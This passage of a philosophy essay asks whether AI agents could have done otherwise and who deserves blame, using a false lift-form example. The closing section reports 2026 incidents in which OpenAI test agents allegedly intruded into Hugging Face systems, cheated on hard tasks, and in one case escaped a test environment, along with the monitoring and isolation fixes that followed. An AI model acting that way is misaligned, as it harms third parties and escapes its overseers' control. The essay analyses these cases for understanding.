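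An agent doesn't have to produce different results to be able to do otherwise, either. List's friends can predict that he won't order wine in a restaurant, because he dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, but he could still order it. In the same sense, an agent that signs in all hundred runs might have been able to email. If the operator doubles the temperature, the expected number of emails rises from about five to about eighteen while the model's scores stay the same, but it would be strange to say that the agent had become more able to report the form.

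Chance can also affect what the agent does before it has given any reasons. The model calculates each token from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens, so a run that opens with "Before signing" may lead to an email, and one that opens with "The form is ready" may lead to a signature. Both runs may contain sensible-looking reasons that follow from the opening words.

A better test is to change the reasons. If two agents each sign in 95 runs out of a hundred, repeating the same input won't distinguish them. The engineer then adds a note to the records that the brakes failed yesterday. One agent still signs 95 times, but the other signs only four times, and reordering the files doesn't change its behaviour. This second agent shows some of the reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require of people, although the engineer would need to test many more cases to rule out a simple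 reaction to the word "failed".

### Training and character

Developers could stop the agent from signing false forms in two ways. They could make the software reject the command to sign whenever the records show no test, which would remove the option. Or they could train the model by rewarding refusals until the probability that it signs a false form falls to one in a billion. After this training, the agent could still give the command, and the software would still carry it out.

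If only acts with a non-negligible probability count as options, training removes the option as thoroughly as the software block does. But the same rule would take options away from decent people. A clerk whose parents brought her up to be honest may be just as unlikely to sign, yet people say she won't sign, not that she can't. Similarly, List reads Luther's "I can do no other" as meaning that he could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

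A very low probability can also come from something that is not a value. An honest clerk will sign once she learns that an engineer did test the brakes and a computer fault deleted the entry, but a clerk with a phobia about signing documents still won't. If the trained agent signs when it has good evidence of a test and refuses when it doesn't, including in situations unlike those in its training, then training has given it something like a character. If it refuses every form that contains the word "brakes", the result is more like the phobia. Both kinds of agent might give a false signature the same one-in-a-billion probability, so developers can't tell from that number which kind they have made.

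Children don't choose their upbringing, so the fact that developers made the agent honest doesn't by itself show that its honesty isn't its own. A more promising difference is that a child can ask why lying is wrong, argue about it and later reject what her parents taught her. Most deployed models keep the same parameters after training, so an objection that a model raises in one conversation doesn't usually change how it behaves in the next. Keshet would add that a model can't endorse or reject anything as its own. If he is right, training gives the agent only a disposition to refuse, but the agent can still sign, because the command works and the model can produce it.

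## Blaming, correcting and answering for artificial systems

Suppose the lift company gives the same form to its AI agent and to a human clerk. Each can only sign it, return it unsigned or email the safety inspector. Each has records showing that no engineer tested the brakes, and each signs. Assume, as List does, that the agent really could have sent the email. The clerk's colleagues might resent her for signing, but they would probably just ask an engineer to fix the agent. If they are right to respond differently, the reason can't be the number of options each had.

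### One act, two agents

The counting claim implies that the clerk and the agent deserve equal blame, because each had three options. The threshold claim doesn't distinguish them either, because both had a suitable alternative. As the toddler example showed, both claims need a separate condition for who can deserve blame at all, and only that condition could distinguish the clerk from the agent.

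A stranger result of the best-alternative claim is that the agent can be more blameworthy than a clerk for signing. Suppose the company disables email, so the only alternative to signing is returning the form, and the manager dismisses any clerk who returns it. As before, the probability of an accident is 0.5 after signing and 0.1 after refusing. Losing her job has a cost of 60 and N is 100, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the clerk a score of 0.16. The agent has no wages or home to lose, and if its cost of refusing is 0, it scores 0.4, two and a half times as much.

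We could say that the agent loses something by refusing, such as the reward it would have received in training for finishing the task. But missing a reward is a loss to the agent only if something can matter to it. If nothing can, the agent can't plead that refusing would have meant too great a loss, but we also have reason to doubt that it can be blameworthy.

On the actual-causes claim, the clerk is blameworthy because she signed out of indifference to the passengers. The agent signed because its training and inputs made that the likely output. Whether this amounts to indifference, or to anything else we could hold against it, depends on whether the agent can grasp the reasons against signing.

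| Claim | Human clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Blame according to her three options | The same, unless a separate condition exempts it |
| Threshold | Blameworthy | The same, unless a separate condition exempts it |
| Best-alternative | Less blame if refusing would cost her job | More than the clerk if it has nothing to lose, unless exempt |
| Actual-causes | Blameworthy for her indifference | Depends on whether it can grasp and act on moral reasons |

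### Whether the system is exempt

In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that language models can merit praise and blame. They often reason through moral dilemmas more thoroughly than many people do, and whether an argument persuades them depends on its strength. Their outputs depend on their parameters, their input and chance, much as human acts depend on genes, environment and chance.

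Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes the opposite, that AI systems can at best mimic moral reasoning and can't judge whether their own output makes sense. Gogoshin concedes that people, too, often follow moral rules just to avoid censure, but thinks they can act directly on moral reasons and often do. The dispute is therefore about whether AI systems have that capacity, and fluent moral reasoning in their output is only partial evidence that they do. An agent gives better evidence if it refuses to sign when passengers are at risk and keeps refusing when a user offers a bad argument. Users can sometimes trick models into dropping their safeguards, which timfduffy compares to the way genes or upbringing can leave a person less able to respond to moral reasons. That comparison would support partly excusing the model, but if almost any trick worked,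 it would be hard to credit the model with the capacity at all.

A common reason for exempting AI systems from responsibility is that they aren't conscious. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, distinguishes "standardists", who think moral agency requires particular internal states, from "functionalists", who think the right behaviour and reactions are enough. Søvik is a standardist and believes that humans have a non-physical consciousness that robots lack, but he argues that a robot could still be responsible to a large degree without it. On his view, which adapts Vargas's, an agent is capable of responsibility if holding it responsible can change what it does through a normal process of deliberation. Its free will grows as it remembers how its choices turned out and those memories influence later choices.

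Memory may then be a bigger problem for the signing agent than consciousness. If it remembers nothing from one form to the next, it has no past choices to learn from. An agent with lasting memory would come closer to meeting Søvik's conditions. But anyone who thinks that deserving blame means deserving to feel guilty will still require consciousness. timfduffy claims to have no idea whether models have the kind of consciousness that desert might require, and relies mainly on the good that holding them responsible could do. So the argument supports treating models as moral agents more than it supports the claim that they deserve blame.

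In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gives another reason for exempting machines, which is that nobody could punish them. We could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse, and unless we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person, so an army that sent it to war to spare human soldiers would be putting another soldier at risk.

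However, blame doesn't always require the possibility of punishment, since a dead clerk can still deserve blame. timfduffy wants people to treat models as moral agents but opposes rewarding or punishing them, because incentives work only while people control the models, and a model that is motivated to be good doesn't need incentives. The comparison with the clerk is limited, because she could care about what others thought of her while she was alive, and it is unclear whether the agent can care about anything.

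### What correction changes

Whether or not the agent is blameworthy, its owners can correct it. Retraining changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. A software block on false signatures doesn't change the weights, so the agent would be as likely to sign as before if someone removed the block. The owners can also withdraw the agent from service, which prevents further harm but ends its useful work. Withdrawal doesn't improve the system, and if the developer has published the weights, other people can keep running it.

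Correction gets more complicated when many copies share one set of weights. Suppose a thousand copies of the agent each receive one form for an untested lift, and the weights give each copy a one-in-a-thousand chance of signing. The chance of at least one false signature is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If exactly one copy signs, the other 999 have done nothing wrong, but they have the same disposition and only chance kept them from signing. If luck can't affect the degree of blame, as Zimmerman holds, then all thousand copies would be equally blameworthy if one were.

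timfduffy leans tentatively toward holding the particular instance responsible instead of the model, because models have only a loose identity across conversations and little or no memory between them. The comparison is with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a person's history splits into branches. It seems wrong to blame someone for what a version of her did in a branch that split off long ago, but less wrong if the two branches are very similar. By that standard, copies that differ only in the form they received might share responsibility after all.

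Retraining can't target one instance in this way. The run that produced the signature may already have ended, so engineers change the weights, which changes every copy that later uses them. When all the copies share the fault, there is little reason to call this unfair, though it would be unfair to send 999 honest clerks on a remedial course because a colleague forged a form. If each copy keeps its own notes, however, the copies can come to differ, and engineers may need to correct only one copy's notes.

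This makes it harder to justify blaming models by the effects of blame. Reproaching the instance that signed may improve the rest of one conversation, but a lasting improvement usually requires changing the weights or stored notes. timfduffy suggests putting arguments for moral responsibility into training data, which could produce a lasting change, but the models that benefit would not include the instance that did wrong.

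### What would be lost without blame

Gogoshin argues that correcting AI systems without blaming them loses little of value. On this account, holding people responsible serves mainly to encourage responsible behaviour and to get wrongdoers to apologise and repair the harm they have done.

Blame is an unreliable way to encourage responsible behaviour because it can teach people to avoid censure instead of harm. In an example Gogoshin borrows from the philosopher Bruce Waller, Toyota once punished assembly workers for mistakes, so they hid the mistakes, and small defects grew into large ones. The company later valued reports of problems and looked for causes in the whole process, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller reports a similar improvement in air traffic control. Other changes may have contributed to both improvements, but the cases show that an organisation can correct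 mistakes without blaming individuals. Gogoshin adds that AI systems, unlike humans, "can be readily reformed".

Blame is harder to replace as a way of getting wrongdoers to make amends. Retraining the agent does nothing for a passenger who has broken her leg in the lift. She may want an explanation, an apology and compensation, and she will have to get them from the company. Gogoshin answers that human wrongdoers often fail to provide these too, and would put more effort into decisions made before deployment. Everyone with a legitimate stake should know what a system does and how often it fails, and consent to its use.

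That would give passengers some control over the risk, but only if they could refuse. The workers in the Toyota example also had reason to report mistakes once it was safe to do so. A company that saves money by hiding its agent's mistakes may have no such reason, so ceasing to blame the agent is much easier to defend than ceasing to blame the company.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that the company might not be responsible either. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, introduced this worry in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

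1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of what a learning machine does.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias argues that control requires knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and choosing from "a suitable set of available alternative actions". In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

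Most deployed language models don't change their weights in use, so a developer can test the same model that customers will get. The second premise is still plausible for these models, but mainly because no developer can test every text a model might receive.

Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too costly. He argues:

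1. It is permissible to use a kind of weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they gave warning of the risk, or if the machine made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer isn't responsible, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.
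5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He thinks we treat people like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but don't understand them well enough to be responsible. Their commanders don't fully control the children, so nobody seems responsible for the particular killings.

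This comparison also suggests a reply. A commander who sends children into battle could have kept them out of it, and is gravely blameworthy for sending them even if he couldn't control whom they shot. The particular killings might fall outside the scope of his responsibility, but his degree of blameworthiness for creating the danger could still be high. Likewise, the officer in Sparrow's example chose to send a machine that would select its own target.

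### People with alternatives of their own

The developer of the signing agent could have tested it on records with missing inspections. The lift company could have blocked false signatures or kept a human in the job, and a supervisor could have checked a sample of the forms. All of them had alternatives, whether or not the agent did. According to the best-alternative claim, the blame each deserves depends on how much their best alternative would have helped and what it would have demanded of them.

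Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, but notes that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. But if using the program is better than any alternative, deploying it may be justified, and nobody need be blameworthy for its occasional errors. Matthias says that society already bears the cost of some accidents collectively when nobody is at fault. Having nobody to blame is more troubling when someone ignored a safer alternative.

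Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. There can be a gap in one without a gap in the others. For example, an engineer might be unable to explain why the agent signed, even though the company is plainly culpable for giving it the job.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person who takes a prestigious office should agree to answer for what autonomous weapons do, even if that person didn't cause it. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) would assign responsibility through the military chain of command. Such arrangements can settle who must explain, apologise or pay. But an agreement can't make an officer blameworthy for a killing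 she could do nothing about, although she might be blameworthy for making the agreement recklessly.

Matthias later put more emphasis on those who hold power over the technology. He argued in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on the big technology firms and wealthy people who can get away with breaking the rules.

### The overseer with one real option

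Companies and armies often promise that a human will approve a machine's decisions. Sparrow doubts this will last in war, because fighting may become too fast for people to follow and an enemy can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. Matthias similarly thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast for her.

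Suppose the lift company makes a supervisor approve 2,000 of the agent's forms in an eight-hour day. She has 14.4 seconds for each and can't see the records behind them. She can click "approve" or "reject", so by the definition used here she has two options. But she can't tell which forms to reject, and if she rejected them all, the company would replace her. In the drone experiment, people left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash, and she would be largely justified in feeling the same way about her approvals.

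The manager who designed her job had better alternatives. He could have given her the records, fewer forms or the authority to halt the agent. Adding buttons labelled "query", "defer" and "escalate" would not make her more blameworthy if none of them gave her a practical way to catch a false form.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people in the UK and US assign blame when a human and an AI system both contribute to a harm. Participants read about a fictional theft from bank accounts. In some versions a human instructed an AI system, and in others the roles were reversed. The instruction was either to make money by hacking bank accounts or just to make money, in which case the one who received it chose to hack. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

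| Who hacked the accounts | Instruction | Blame for the hacker | Blame for the instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Human | Hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI | Make money | 74 | 50 |
| Human | Make money | 94 | 26 |

For the same act on the same instruction, people blamed the human more than the AI. They still blamed the AI, and when it chose the method itself, they blamed it more than the person who had asked for money. Under a direct order to hack, blame was 27 points lower for the AI but only 7 points lower for the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to depart from its instructions. If so, judgements about what an agent could have done influence blame even when the story lists no alternatives.

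In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the method, and its average blame was 73, almost the same as when it chose only the method. This result does not support the counting claim, although the experiment varied the AI's autonomy, not the number of its options.

The same researchers added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the developer similarly in both cases. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the human user but hardly affected those of the AI. When the researchers instead described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plan, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. The user's options and conduct hadn't changed, so this drop is hard to justify as a judgement of what the user deserved. Many of these comparisons are between separately recruited groups, and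 the paper reports analysing 162 people in an experiment that recruited 159, so small differences deserve little weight.

Other studies that Carro and Lagnado review found mixed results. With self-driving vehicles, people tend to blame the system more than the human. In a farming example, people blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same decision, and in healthcare they judged humans and AI about equally. In another study, people who attributed more of a mind to an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

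### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, which were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

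OpenAI answered publicly for the Hugging Face breach, which is different from accepting legal liability. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the company's transparency but thought it would be better to be able to trust its people.

OpenAI also seems to have had options. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach, and its investigation found evidence that training may have played a part. In an analysis reported in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors say that an agent that couldn't solve a task in the test got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. The agents could have admitted failure, but the marking gave them no incentive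 to do so, and OpenAI could have changed the marking.

OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The change in diagnosis changed what the company set out to correct. Better barriers can address the security problem without making the models less inclined to use such strategies.

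Many of the announced changes were restrictions and monitoring, including stronger isolation, less internet access, alerts to staff within 30 minutes and an automatic pause if a problem remained unresolved. CyberScoop also reports OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used for the public version of ChatGPT. Changing an agent's surroundings can therefore greatly improve its behaviour even if its weights stay the same, but the improvement may disappear when someone runs it without those changes.

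On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that he accuses them of inadequate testing and safeguards and is seeking civil penalties and an order to fix the problem. No court has yet tested the allegations. His office said the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

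The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. A court could decide whether OpenAI should have set up an automatic stop for the run without deciding whether the agent could have done otherwise.
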